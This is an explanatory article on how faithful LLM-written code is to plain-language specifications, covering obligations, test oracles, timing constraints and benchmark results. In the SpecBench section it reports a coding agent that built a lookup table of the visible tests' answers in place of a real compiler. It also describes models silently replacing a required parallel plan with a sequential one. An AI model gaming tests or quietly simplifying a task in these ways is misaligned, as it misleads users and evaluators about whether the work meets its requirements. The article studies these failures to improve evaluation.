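# Specification fidelity in code written by language models: timing, control flow and stopping rules

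## What it means for code to be faithful to a specification

A specification is a statement of what a program must do. Most engineers write specifications in ordinary prose, as a list of requirements, a ticket or a message to a colleague, though some use mathematical notation. Large language models can turn such prose directly into source code, but the code may run without doing what the prose requires.

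Code is *faithful* to its specification when it meets every stated obligation and contains free choices only where the specification leaves something open. An *obligation* is one requirement that a person or a machine can check separately, such as the interval between two sensor readings. Checking an obligation requires a *trace*, the time-stamped record of the events a program produces in one run, and an *oracle*, which determines whether the recorded behaviour is right. An oracle can be a test, a checking program, a trusted second program or a person.

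### A pump controller in four sentences

Four sentences are enough to raise most of the difficulties. They specify a controller for a pump that refills a tank:

> Read the tank level every 2 seconds. If two consecutive readings are below 20%, run the pump for 30 seconds and take no readings while it runs. Stop after three pump runs or ten minutes, whichever comes first. If the ten minutes end during a pump run, let the run finish.

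The Python function below is faithful to them, provided that reading the sensor and switching the pump take almost no time. Its arguments are a clock, a sensor and a pump, and `sleep_until` returns immediately if the given moment has already passed.

```python
def control(clock, sensor, pump):
    end = clock.now() + 600          # ten minutes
    next_read = clock.now()
    low = 0                          # low readings in a row
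    runs = 0                         # pump runs so far

    while runs < 3:
        clock.sleep_until(min(next_read, end))
        if clock.now() >= end:
            break
        low = low + 1 if sensor.read() < 20 else 0
        next_read += 2
        if low >= 2:
            pump.on()
            next_read = clock.now() + 30
            clock.sleep_until(next_read)
            pump.off()
            runs += 1
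            low = 0                  # a free choice
```

Suppose the tank stands at 18%, then at 17%, and fills only slowly. The trace begins like this:

```
 0 s   reading 18%
 2 s   reading 17%
 2 s   pump on
32 s   pump off
32 s   reading 19%
34 s   reading 24%
```

The four sentences contain seven obligations.

| | Obligation | How the function meets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take a reading every 2 seconds while the pump is off. | `next_read` moves on by 2 after each reading, and the loop waits for it. |
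| 2 | Start the pump when two consecutive readings are below 20%, and at no other time. | `low` counts low readings in a row; a reading of 20% or more sets it back to 0. |
| 3 | Keep the pump on for 30 seconds. | The function waits 30 seconds between `pump.on()` and `pump.off()`. |
| 4 | Take no readings during a pump run. | The only call to `sensor.read()` lies outside that wait. |
| 5 | Stop after the third pump run. | The loop continues only while `runs < 3`. |
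| 6 | Stop at ten minutes if the third run has not come first. | No wait for a reading lasts past `end`, and the loop breaks there. |
| 7 | Let a pump run that has begun finish. | The function looks at the ten-minute limit only between runs. |

The words "and at no other time" in obligation 2 are an addition, since "if" alone does not logically forbid a program from running the pump at other times. Engineers would still read the instruction as forbidding it, and specifications in plain language rely on common readings of this kind.

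Someone else might divide the same sentences into six obligations or eight, which can change a program's score. Under *strict* adherence, a program passes only if it meets every obligation. *Partial* adherence is the average share of obligations met. A controller that reads the tank every 3 seconds but is otherwise correct meets six of the seven obligations, so its partial score is 86% and its strict score is zero. If obligations 5 and 6 counted as one, its partial score would drop to 83% and its strict score would still be zero.

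### Four properties that people run together

*Executable* code parses, compiles and runs without error, but it may not do what its specification requires. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of the use of language models to judge software, uses a leap-year function as an example. A version that returns true for every year divisible by 4 runs without error but returns the wrong answer for 1900, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400.

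Code is *functionally correct* if it gives the expected outputs on a chosen set of tests. The leap-year function is therefore executable but not functionally correct on a set that includes 1900, though it would be functionally correct on a set containing only 2023 and 2024. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, measured the gap between executability and functional correctness in code for programmable logic controllers, industrial computers that repeat a cycle, called a scan, of reading inputs, executing their logic and updating outputs. Eight language models, each used with four generation methods, attempted 301 tasks, and the evaluators compared every output with that of a reference program after every scan. Of the 9,632 results, 83.99% compiled and 72.07% passed. Roughly one in seven of the programs that compiled therefore failed, though some of those failures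 were due to rounding differences rather than faults in the control logic.

Code can also pass all its tests while ignoring an *instruction*. In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give the example of a request for a function that returns the n-th Fibonacci number and uses a `for` loop. A recursive function returns the right numbers but disregards the loop requirement. To see how common this is, they took about 2,200 existing programming tasks and added to each five instructions from a list of 30 that software can check automatically, such as maximum line length, number of branches per function and documentation style. The best of 31 models followed all five in 46.75% of the tasks on one benchmark and 40.95% on the other. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. But any model that followed each instruction 86% of the time, independently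 of the others, would follow all five only about 47% of the time.

None of those 30 instructions concerns what a program does from one second to the next. Code can get this behaviour wrong, and so lack *fidelity*, even when it passes its tests and follows every instruction that anyone verified. One example is a four-bit shift register from the study by Chen and colleagues. On a signal, each bit should take the old value of its neighbour, and the first bit should take a new input. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the program in the language the task called for, but assigned the bits in forward order, so the new input was copied into all four at once. With the register at 1111 and a new input of 0, the correct result is 0111; the program produced 0000. Two scans later a reset cleared the register and the outputs agreed again. The program compiled and ran to completion, and a test that checked only the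 final outputs would have passed it.

Faithful code usually has to run, since a controller that crashes takes no readings, but it can still fail the tests. Fidelity therefore does not imply the other three properties. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes a "Specification-Oracle Gap", in which tests enforce constraints that the problem description lacks, and gives a task from the web framework Django as an example. A patch can do everything the description requires and still fail because the model did not guess an unstated requirement.

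### Fidelity as inclusion of behaviours

The idea of meeting every obligation had an exact definition long before language models. In *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, Abadi and Lamport (1988) observe that a relation between inputs and outputs is enough to specify a simple program, but a complex system needs a description of its behaviours, meaning its possible sequences of inputs and outputs. A specification then amounts to a set of permitted behaviours. One description of a system implements another if every externally visible behaviour it allows is also allowed by the other.

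Write $B(P)$ for the set of traces that a program $P$ can produce, over every course the tank level might take, and $A(S)$ for the set of traces that the specification $S$ allows. Then

$$P \text{ is faithful to } S \quad\text{if and only if}\quad B(P) \subseteq A(S).$$

Each obligation is itself a set of traces, namely those that meet it. The pump specification allows whatever lies in all seven sets at once:

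$$A(S) = O_1 \cap O_2 \cap \dots \cap O_7.$$

Each added obligation either shrinks $A(S)$ or leaves it unchanged. One trace outside any of the seven sets is enough to show that a program is unfaithful.

Showing that a program is faithful is much harder, because the definition covers every trace the program can produce, and a test run yields only one. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of formally verified algorithms, makes the same distinction between passing a finite set of unit tests and having a verifier certify the code for all possible inputs. A drawback of the stricter standard is that the benchmark counts a correct program without a proof as a failure.

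The definition concerns only what an outside observer could see. In a review at the front of Abadi and Lamport's report, Jim Saxe illustrates this with a client who orders a box with one circuit inside and receives an epoxy brick containing a different one. The client cannot discover the exchange without breaking the brick open, so long as every behaviour of the substitute matches some behaviour of the circuit ordered. The variable `low` in the pump controller is similarly hidden from an observer, so a function that kept the last two readings in a list would be equally faithful. For the same reason, inclusion of behaviours cannot capture an instruction such as "use a `for` loop", which concerns the text of the program and can be checked only by reading the source, not from a trace.

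The inclusion also runs in one direction only, so a faithful program need not produce every behaviour that the specification allows. If the fourth obligation, that there be no readings during a pump run, were the only one, a function that ends immediately would be faithful. Abadi and Lamport therefore describe permitted behaviours by two kinds of property. Safety properties rule out harmful events, and liveness properties require that some desired event eventually happen. In the pump specification, the first obligation rules out the idle program, since a trace without readings lies outside $O_1$.

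### Violating an obligation and filling a gap

The last line of the function, `low = 0`, discards the two low readings once the pump has run. The four sentences neither require nor forbid this. If the next reading is also low, one can argue that it forms a pair with the low reading from before the run, since no reading came between them and they are literally consecutive. One can also argue that 30 seconds of pumping have made the old reading worthless as evidence about the tank, so the controller should start counting again.

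Deleting the line gives the other version. In the trace above, that version would restart the pump as soon as it read 19% at second 32. The original function waits, reads 24% two seconds later and leaves the pump off. If the tank stays low throughout, the original function finishes its third run at second 96 and the altered one at second 92. An engineer might have good reason to prefer one, but both are faithful because their traces lie inside $A(S)$.

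By contrast, a controller that starts the pump after a single low reading violates the specification, which requires two. Its traces fall outside $O_2$, even though the design may also seem sensible, perhaps more cautious. Whether a difference in behaviour is a violation or a permitted choice depends on whether an obligation covers it, not on how large or reasonable the difference is.

A violation of a specification can easily be mistaken for a legitimate choice. In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), language models plan the movements of vehicles from instructions in plain language. One instruction required two trucks to drive to their targets in parallel. The models first planned it that way, but after the control software reported violations of the collision constraint, they sometimes changed the plan so that one truck drove after the other. The new plan was safe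 and executable and passed every automatic check, but the evaluators counted it as a failure because the instruction included "in parallel". Without those words, the same plan would have been a legitimate way to fill a gap in the instruction. When a model makes such a replacement without telling the user, the result is a *silent simplification*.

Plain-language specifications normally have gaps. The pump controller's specification also leaves open whether the first reading comes at once or after 2 seconds, what should happen if the sensor fails, and how late a reading may be before it breaks the 2-second rule. A model that writes the code must settle all of these somehow, and *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on under-specification, describes the model as guessing what the developer wants.

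Some of the errors that benchmarks record are probably wrong guesses about details the prompt left out. *More Than a Score* (Zi, Menon and Guha, 2025) varied the amount of detail in the prompts for existing programming tasks. On a set of parallel-programming problems, one open model with 14 billion parameters solved 66.7% with the original descriptions and 96.7% with the most detailed ones. Explicit input and output formats, edge cases and step-by-step breakdowns accounted for much of the gain. The 96.7% figure overstates the effect, because the researchers wrote the detailed prompts from the reference solutions and rewrote those on which this same model did badly. The gain also does not prove that every original description was incomplete, since a step-by-step breakdown helps even when nothing is missing. Still, a failed test alone is not enough to tell whether the model violated a requirement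 or made a different choice from the test's author where the specification allowed one.

### The oracle problem

To judge a trace, someone must already know the right behaviour. Testers call the difficulty of getting that knowledge in usable form the *oracle problem*. It hardly arises for leap years, because anyone can look up the rule. For the pump controller, testers must get the knowledge from the four sentences and, in cases those don't cover, from the person who wrote them.

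Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define the quality of an oracle by comparison with an ideal one, the ground truth $G$, which always gives the right answer and which nobody possesses outside trivial cases. For an oracle $D$ and an observed behaviour $a$:

$$D \text{ is sound if } D(a) \Rightarrow G(a), \qquad D \text{ is complete if } G(a) \Rightarrow D(a).$$

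An oracle is sound if it never accepts wrong behaviour, so the check that looks only at the shift register's final outputs is unsound. An oracle is complete if it never rejects right behaviour, so the Django tests that enforce unwritten constraints are incomplete. According to Barr and colleagues, an oracle cannot in general be both. They also count execution timing among the things a tester may observe, so the theory allows an oracle to check more than final outputs.

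The easiest oracle to use is a crash, which signals a fault in almost any program, whatever its purpose. Because it doesn't depend on that purpose, it can show only whether the code is executable. Mughal and Bilal propose asking what one would point to in defending an oracle's verdict, which brings out the limits of the other oracles. They distinguish seven answers, including a specification, the existing code, a separate reference program, a person's criteria and the general knowledge of a language model. The choice matters greatly for the pump. If a tester derives the expected results from the code itself, and the code reads the sensor every 3 seconds, the test will require a 3-second interval even if the specification sets a different one. Agreement among several programs written by the same model is also weak support, since they may share a misreading of the specification.

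Just over half of the 83 studies in their review use oracles that do not rely on a specification. These oracles are useful, particularly for old software that never had a specification or no longer has one. However, they cannot establish fidelity, because fidelity is a relation between a program and a specification, and they check only the program.

Judging code against a reference program risks failing code that follows the specification. The specification may leave a point open, but the reference must do something at that point, and the comparison then requires every other program to do the same. If evaluators adopted the function above as their reference, the version without `low = 0` would fail at second 32 without violating the specification. Chen and colleagues, whose benchmark requires exact agreement with hidden reference programs, had two engineers review each task description against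 its reference, revise some of the descriptions and programs, and discard four of the 305 tasks. They claim only that a passing program agrees with the reference on the scenarios they ran, provided the reference itself is valid.

*PLCWorld* (2026), a benchmark that runs generated controllers against simulated industrial plants, adds a two-way audit between the published specification and the evaluator. It compares the published obligations with the conditions that the evaluator checks, which can expose an untested obligation. It also looks for a basis in the specification for each condition, which can expose a test of something the specification doesn't require. In the terms of Barr and colleagues, the first check guards against unsoundness and the second against incompleteness.

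An audit doesn't help when the people concerned disagree. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls the usual assumption of a single ground truth unreasonable, because software engineering is partly a social process and one engineer's or user's oracle may differ from another's. Two operators of the same tank could firmly disagree about the low reading from before the pump run. The specification's four sentences don't settle the question, so an oracle has to accept both behaviours until someone adds a sentence that does.

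Writing the specification in a formal language would make the question explicit, but someone would still have to answer it. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that formal methods move the need for precision to the specification rather than remove it. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of 1,006 competitive-programming problems, suggests that writing a precise specification is hard for language models too. The strongest model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, wrote correct code from the plain-language description in 97.51% of cases and a correct formal specification in 57.16%. Part of the difference may arise because models are trained on far less formal notation than ordinary code. But contest problems specify the required result with unusual care, and few requests for a pump controller will be as complete.

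## Why code that runs and passes tests can still be unfaithful

People usually check a language model's program by running it and trying some tests, but a program can run cleanly, pass its tests and still break an obligation about timing, order or stopping. A clean run shows only that the program didn't crash. A test covers one input out of very many and usually checks only the final output. These obligations concern the whole execution trace, and some matter only in rare circumstances, such as when a pump run is still under way as the ten minutes end.

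### Three faults that two tests miss

An engineer in a hurry might test the pump controller twice, once with the tank held at 50%, expecting no pump runs, and once with it held at 10%, expecting three. Each edit below changes one line of the faithful function.

| Edited line | What goes wrong | What a test needs in order to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| `next_read += 3` | Readings come every 3 seconds instead of every 2. | A record of when the readings happen |
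| `low = low + 1 if sensor.read() < 20 else low` | A high reading no longer resets the count, so any two low readings start the pump. | A tank level that goes low, high and low again |
| `clock.sleep_until(min(next_read, end))` after `pump.on()` | The ten-minute limit cuts a pump run short. | A pump run that overlaps the limit, and a record of how long it lasts |

Each edited function passes both tests. So does a function with all three edits, although it meets only three of the seven obligations.

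Let $x$ be one possible course of the tank level, $P(x)$ the trace that the program produces for it, and $v$ the part of the trace that the tester examines, which here is the number of pump runs. Passing $n$ tests means

$$v(P(x_i)) = y_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n,$$

where $y_i$ is the expected result. Fidelity, the inclusion $B(P) \subseteq A(S)$ taken one input at a time, means

$$P(x) \in A(S) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

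The two conditions differ in which inputs they cover and how much of each trace they take into account. The tests don't detect the 3-second interval because $v$ discards the times of the readings. They don't detect the counting fault because the edited function produces the same traces as the faithful one on these two inputs, so even a complete record would not reveal it.

Tests can't cover every possible input. In ten minutes without pumping, the controller takes 300 readings, each of them low or not low. About $6 \times 10^{62}$ sequences of 300 readings have no two low readings in a row, and that count leaves out every sequence in which the pump starts.

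### What a clean run is worth

A study of digital signatures gives some idea of how far code that runs can depart from its specification. PKCS#1 v1.5 is a widely used standard for RSA signatures, which let a recipient check that a message comes from its sender. Before signing, the sender's software arranges the data in a fixed layout: two set bytes, a stretch of padding, a separator, and a block that identifies a hash algorithm and contains the hash of the message. Some software libraries accept data that breaks this layout, and attackers can sometimes exploit this to forge signatures.

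Kozyreva and Hoque (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5*, tried to find these libraries by feeding them malformed data. They wrote the layout as a formal grammar with 20 rules and 8 constraints, one of which requires at least 8 bytes of padding. A program then made 1,500 variants of the grammar through random changes, such as removing a field or reversing an inequality. For each variant, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano wrote a Python script that was supposed to generate data conforming to the altered grammar. Because of these changes, a faithful script often had to produce data that the real standard forbids.

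Of the 1,500 scripts, 1,442 ran at the first attempt and another 55 ran after the model received the error message and repaired them. Kozyreva and Hoque call this combined share, 99.8%, operational reliability. The altered grammar was correctly implemented in 262 scripts, or 17.5%, a share they call semantic fidelity. Three scripts never ran, and the researchers sorted those that ran but were incorrect by how they deviated.

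| Deviation | Scripts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The grammar contradicts itself, and the script drops some of its constraints | 440 | 29.3% |
| The script implements the alteration but gets the length of the padding wrong | 402 | 26.8% |
| The script implements only part of the alteration, for no apparent reason | 270 | 18.0% |
| The script prints random strings unrelated to the grammar | 106 | 7.1% |
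| The script ignores the alteration and produces ordinary, valid data | 17 | 1.1% |

The padding errors are arithmetic mistakes. Padding has to fill whatever space the other fields leave, so if a change adds a byte to another field, the padding must shrink by one byte. Many scripts used a fixed length or a simplified formula instead.

Scripts that ignored the alteration made up 8.1% of cases in which only a constraint had changed, and 0.8% of cases in which the operators had changed the structure without regard to field lengths. Kozyreva and Hoque suggest that the model is more likely to fall back on what it already knows about a standard when the altered grammar is close to that standard.

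The faults were hard to see in the output. The prompt required random variation, and in every class of deviation, 98.9% to 100% of the scripts produced data of varying length. An observer would have seen a stream of different byte strings, just as with a correct script. To notice a padding error, they would have had to compare the field lengths with the altered grammar.

The 99.8% figure was much easier to reach because the prompt required every script to terminate and to print something even if generation failed, using random strings as a last resort. It also instructed the model to ignore constraints that it could not enforce. In the 440 cases where the grammar contradicted itself, no script could have been faithful, because no data can satisfy such a grammar. Leaving those cases out raises the faithful share to about 25%. The study covers one protocol and one small model, and the sorting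 involved judgement, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the gap would be for a stronger model.

Earlier researchers had identified 13 kinds of violation in these libraries, and the new method reproduced 10 of them. It missed the other three because the scripts did not follow the altered grammars, although the grammars themselves were suitable. The problem also occurs outside binary formats. In an evaluation of generated music programs, described in the section on timing constraints, 81% compiled but 16% met every obligation.

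### Visible tests and held-out tests

Passing tests is more demanding than running without errors. But coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise code over many steps, often receive the tests along with the specification and keep revising until the tests pass. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how well passing the tests indicates that code follows the specification under those conditions.

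Their benchmark has 30 tasks, from a parser for the JSON data format, with a reference program of about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task comes with a plain-language specification and a set of visible tests, most of which exercise one feature at a time. For a database, for example, they check separately that a query can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. The held-out tests, which the agent never receives, combine these features in a single query. They add no new requirements, and for every task the reference program passes both sets. The measure is a simple difference between pass rates:

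$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}.$$

The most extreme result came from a task to write a C compiler. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, GCC, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each program in the table and emitted code that printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure for choosing between candidates selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. Programs that return a constant (discussed in the section on silent simplification) are a smaller-scale version of the same trick.

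Such deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, the agent built features that worked on their own but failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because separate pieces of code handled each part of a query and did not share information about the tables. For instance, the grouping code could not find a column that came from a join.

Nearly all agents in the benchmark had close to perfect visible scores, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones, depending on the search procedure. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none had a gap of zero. The gap also tended to grow with program size, and its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The fit is loose ($R^2$ = 0.21), and some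 small tasks produced larger gaps than some big ones.

Zhao and colleagues call $\Delta$ the *reward hacking* gap, after the term for raising a score in ways that defeat its purpose. The name fits the lookup table but fits the database less well, since an agent may be unable to make the features work together, and Zhao and colleagues say that this failure was not deliberate. The database program is unfaithful whatever the cause, because it could not answer the combined queries that the specification required.

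### What better tests can and cannot do

Better tests would catch these failures. A good engineer would test combined queries from the start, and would catch all three edits to the pump controller with the tests in the right-hand column of the table above. A targeted test for a known obligation often takes little effort. Testers can record times as well as final outputs and choose inputs close to a boundary. The section on how evaluators detect unfaithful code covers these methods.

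Testers do not always need proof. If a program fails in a fraction $p$ of its real conditions of use, the chance that it passes $n$ tests drawn at random from those conditions is $(1-p)^n$. This chance falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds roughly $3/n$, so passing all of 300 such tests is good evidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

If the level falls at a random moment and one run refills the tank, the ten-minute limit cuts the run short only when the second low reading comes between 572 and 598 seconds, which happens in about 5% of cases. Sixty-three random tests would have a 95% chance of including at least one such case. But no number of tests would expose the fault if the tester only counted pump runs and didn't check how long the pump ran.

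The calculation also assumes that nobody chose the program because it passed those same tests. The lookup table violates this assumption, so its 97% applies only to the 46 visible tests.

To narrow the gap, Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the compiler task, and hardly changed on several others. They conclude that richer tests help an agent that could already do the work but lacked a reason to, and can widen the gap where the combinations are hard to get right. Both results are less certain than they appear. The database task has only 11 held-out tests, so a fall of 26 points amounts to about three tests. Harder visible tests can also shrink the gap by lowering the visible score, even if the program is no better.

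A larger test suite can also leave out a whole kind of requirement. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under continuous human supervision. Its developers ran it on the GCC torture suite, a collection of more than 900 C programs widely used to validate compilers, and it passed the whole suite. Zhao and colleagues then ran it on their own tests. It handled over 97% of the valid programs that combined several features, but it also accepted many invalid programs that a C compiler should reject, such as one that calls a two-argument function with three arguments. The torture suite contains only valid programs, so adding another thousand valid programs would not have revealed the fault.

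Gaming seems unlikely in this case, since a person supervised the work throughout and the test suite was a respected one. The supervisors apparently overlooked the same requirement that the suite failed to test. A tester who misses a sentence of the specification will not write a test for it. Zhao and colleagues similarly caution that their own held-out tests are finite, so a small gap does not prove that a program is correct in every situation.

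### Preconditions that standard tests never exercise

Benchmarks of short functions have a similar omission by design. Many functions have *preconditions*, conditions that their inputs must meet, such as a radius greater than zero. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced HumanEval+, an extended version of a standard set of Python tasks, and recorded the preconditions as short checks. It used these checks to remove invalid test inputs, on the grounds that a function's behaviour on such inputs is undefined and an unreasonable basis for judging a model. As a result, a function that accepts a negative radius scores as well as one that rejects it.

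Lim, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Respect Contracts?*, built the missing tests for invalid inputs. A language model translated each task's preconditions, which they call contracts, into logical formulas. A constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying such formulas, then searched for inputs that broke chosen preconditions but met the others. For a function whose radius and height must both be positive, it might return a radius of −2.5 and a height of 5. A generated function passed only if it raised an appropriate error.

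Four open models wrote the code from prompts that described the preconditions in words. On HumanEval+, Google's Gemma 3 passed 84% of the ordinary tasks, but its functions caught violations of only 25% of the preconditions. The other three models caught 28% to 53%. When the prompt also gave an example of an invalid input for each precondition, Gemma caught 91% and the others 70% to 88%, but the models' scores on the ordinary tests fell by 1 to 5 points. With descriptions alone, the models did better on MBPP+, another set of Python tasks with recorded preconditions, catching 58% to 71%.

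*ContractEval* (Lim, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the work, reports results for five open models on 364 tasks. With standard prompts, the models solved 75% to 82% of the tasks but satisfied none of the contracts. The zero is weak evidence of unfaithful code, because the standard descriptions often leave the preconditions unstated. When the prompts stated the preconditions, the models satisfied 23% to 41% of the contracts, which is stronger evidence.

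Whether a missing check breaks the specification depends on the wording. "The radius is positive" can be a promise by the caller, in which case the function may do anything with a negative radius. "Reject a radius that is not positive" requires the function itself to check. The large effect of the examples suggests that the models could often write the checks but did not treat the description as a request for them, so some of the failures are probably misreadings of an ambiguous sentence. The ordinary tests could not have revealed any of these failures, because every input that would trigger them had been filtered out.

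### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that passed

A person who knows the software well can notice things that no test covers. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, counts a patch (a proposed code change) as a success if it passes the project's tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four active maintainers of three of the projects review 296 patches by five language models. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each patch into the project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

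Maintainers are inconsistent judges, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, and METR treated that figure as the ceiling and divided the models' acceptance rates by it, so a model with 34% would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models scored about 24 points lower than under the automated tests, and roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests would not have made it into the project. Without the adjustment, the difference is about 35 points.

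The human baseline of 68% comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars leave this uncertainty out. METR also repeated the analysis with a more lenient criterion, which counted a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to acceptance, and got very similar results. Maintainers being fussy about final details is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

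Maintainers may reject a patch that is faithful to its specification. Their three main reasons for rejection were poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure of the core functionality, which includes not solving the reported problem. Verbose code that ignores a project's style, for example, may still do everything the issue requires. Failures of core functionality are the closest match to infidelity, and The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to them. Since maintainers would reject half of the patches that passed the tests, they judged at most half unfaithful, and probably far fewer.

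METR does not present the result as a limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks, and the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

Tests can also reject valid code, as in the Django example. One reason, according to OpenAI, is that open-source developers write such tests to confirm one particular change. To see how often this happens, METR had the maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. They found valid patches for only one issue, though with so small a sample, the true rate could be several times as high.

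## Timing constraints: intervals, delays, durations and deadlines

A timing constraint specifies when events must happen. A program can violate one even if every event occurs in the right order, so the final output may look correct. Everyday phrases such as "every 2 seconds" and "after 30 seconds" can also each refer to more than one quantity, and code that uses the wrong one still looks plausible.

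In the table, $s_i$ and $e_i$ are the start and end times of the $i$-th event, and $t_a$ and $t_b$ are the times of a trigger and its response.

| Kind | Condition | An example for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | $s_{i+1} - s_i = T$ | Start a reading every 2 seconds. |
| Gap | $s_{i+1} - e_i = G$ | After each reading, wait 2 seconds before the next. |
| Delay | $t_b - t_a \ge d$ | Wait at least 5 seconds after a low reading before starting the pump. |
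| Deadline | $t_b - t_a \le D$ | Start the pump within 1 second of a low reading. |
| Duration | $e_i - s_i = L$ | Keep the pump on for 30 seconds. |
| Rate | $k$ events in every window of length $W$ | Take 30 readings a minute. |

Only the interval and the duration come from the pump's specification. The kinds of timing constraint overlap but are not equivalent. For example, a controller that took 30 readings in the first second of each minute would meet the required rate but not the required interval.

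### The pump's reading interval

The faithful pump controller sleeps until the next reading is due. A more obvious loop sleeps for 2 seconds after each reading:

```python
while clock.now() < end:
    level = sensor.read()     # takes 0.3 s
    clock.sleep(2)
```

This produces a gap of 2 seconds, not an interval of 2 seconds. If a reading takes 0.3 seconds, the readings start at 0, 2.3 and 4.6 seconds, and so on. In ten minutes without a pump run, the loop takes

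$$\left\lfloor \frac{600}{2.3} \right\rfloor + 1 = 261$$

readings, while a controller that starts one every 2 seconds takes 300. "Wait 2 seconds between readings" would permit this loop, but few engineers would read "every 2 seconds" that way.

Some lateness is unavoidable on a real clock, so anyone who checks the interval needs a tolerance, and the way they apply it matters. With a tolerance of half a second, two natural checks are

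$$|s_{i+1} - s_i - 2| \le 0.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad |s_i - 2i| \le 0.5,$$

counting readings from $i = 0$. The loop passes the first check indefinitely, because each interval is only 0.3 seconds too long. It fails the second at the third reading, which is 0.6 seconds behind schedule. By the last reading it is 78 seconds behind.

A test can easily miss the fault. Testers often replace the sensor with a stand-in that returns a value immediately, which makes the gap and the interval the same. To expose the difference, the stand-in has to advance the simulated clock by 0.3 seconds at each reading.

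Counting iterations instead of seconds causes a related error. One reading every 2 seconds for ten minutes makes 300 readings, so a programmer might write `for _ in range(300)` without checking the elapsed time. With the slow sensor, the 300 passes take 690 seconds, or eleven and a half minutes, and each pump run adds about half a minute.

Delays and deadlines are easy to confuse because both can involve the same number. A model asked to start a pump within 1 second of a low reading might write `sleep(1)` followed by `pump.on()`, which makes the requested maximum wait a minimum. No call to `sleep` can guarantee a deadline, because meeting one depends on how long everything between the trigger and the response takes, including any time the program spends waiting on a sensor that hangs.

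### A kick drum an eighth of a cycle late

Music is convenient for measuring timing errors because whether a note comes at the requested time doesn't depend on the listener's taste. In the single-author preprint *Executable but Wrong*, Ding (2026) measured how often language models meet the checkable parts of a musical request. The models wrote programs in Strudel, a browser-based language that describes music as patterns repeating in cycles.

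In the paper's main example, someone asks for a loop at 120 beats per minute with a kick drum on every quarter-cycle and four bass notes per cycle within a certain range of pitch. The relevant part of the drum line is:

```javascript
s("bd*4").late(1/8)
```

The pattern `bd*4` spreads four kicks evenly over the cycle, at 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and `late(1/8)` moves them to 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. If a cycle holds four beats, it lasts 2 seconds and every kick comes a quarter of a second late. The program runs and produces a steady beat, and only the position of the kicks within the cycle is wrong. Checks of interval and rate would both pass, because the kicks are still a quarter of a cycle apart and there are still four per cycle.

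To detect this automatically, Ding turns each request into an *executable contract*, a set of obligations that a machine can check against a trace. The contracts cover four kinds of obligation: tempo, a grid on which notes must begin, a range of pitch, and a number of notes per cycle. For the example, the contract amounts to this:

```
tempo   120 quarter notes per minute
kick    begins at a multiple of 1/4 cycle
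bass    pitch between 36 and 48 (MIDI note numbers)
bass    exactly 4 notes per cycle
scope   from cycle 0 up to, but not including, cycle 4
```

The contract leaves out the choice of instrument sound, the harmony within the range and everything else that the request does not fix. For the grid, the checker takes each note $e$ on the track and tests whether

$$(\text{begin}(e) - o) \bmod g = 0,$$

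where $g$ is the grid step and $o$ the offset of the grid from the start of the cycle. The first kick gives $(1/8 - 0) \bmod 1/4 = 1/8$, so it is off the grid. The checker then returns the broken obligation, the note, the nearest permitted times (0 and 1/4) and the piece of source code responsible.

The printed example seems to contain another fault. Its bass line puts four notes in angle brackets, and Strudel plays notes written that way one per cycle, but the paper lists the requirement of four bass notes per cycle as met. The example is probably a handmade illustration rather than the checker's real output.

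The checker represents times as exact fractions. With ordinary floating-point numbers, 0.3 modulo 0.1 is close to 0.1 instead of 0, so a note that is on time would appear to be almost a full step off. Exact comparison is possible here because the checker reads each note's scheduled time from Strudel instead of measuring the sound, so it cannot detect a delay in the browser or the loudspeaker. A checker for a real pump would have to compare measured times and allow a tolerance.

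Interval boundaries also need a rule. The scope in the contract includes its start and excludes its end, so a note at exactly cycle 4 does not count. A note that began earlier and is still sounding when the scope starts does not count as a new one. The pump needs a similar rule, because counting a reading at exactly 600 seconds would give 301 readings instead of 300.

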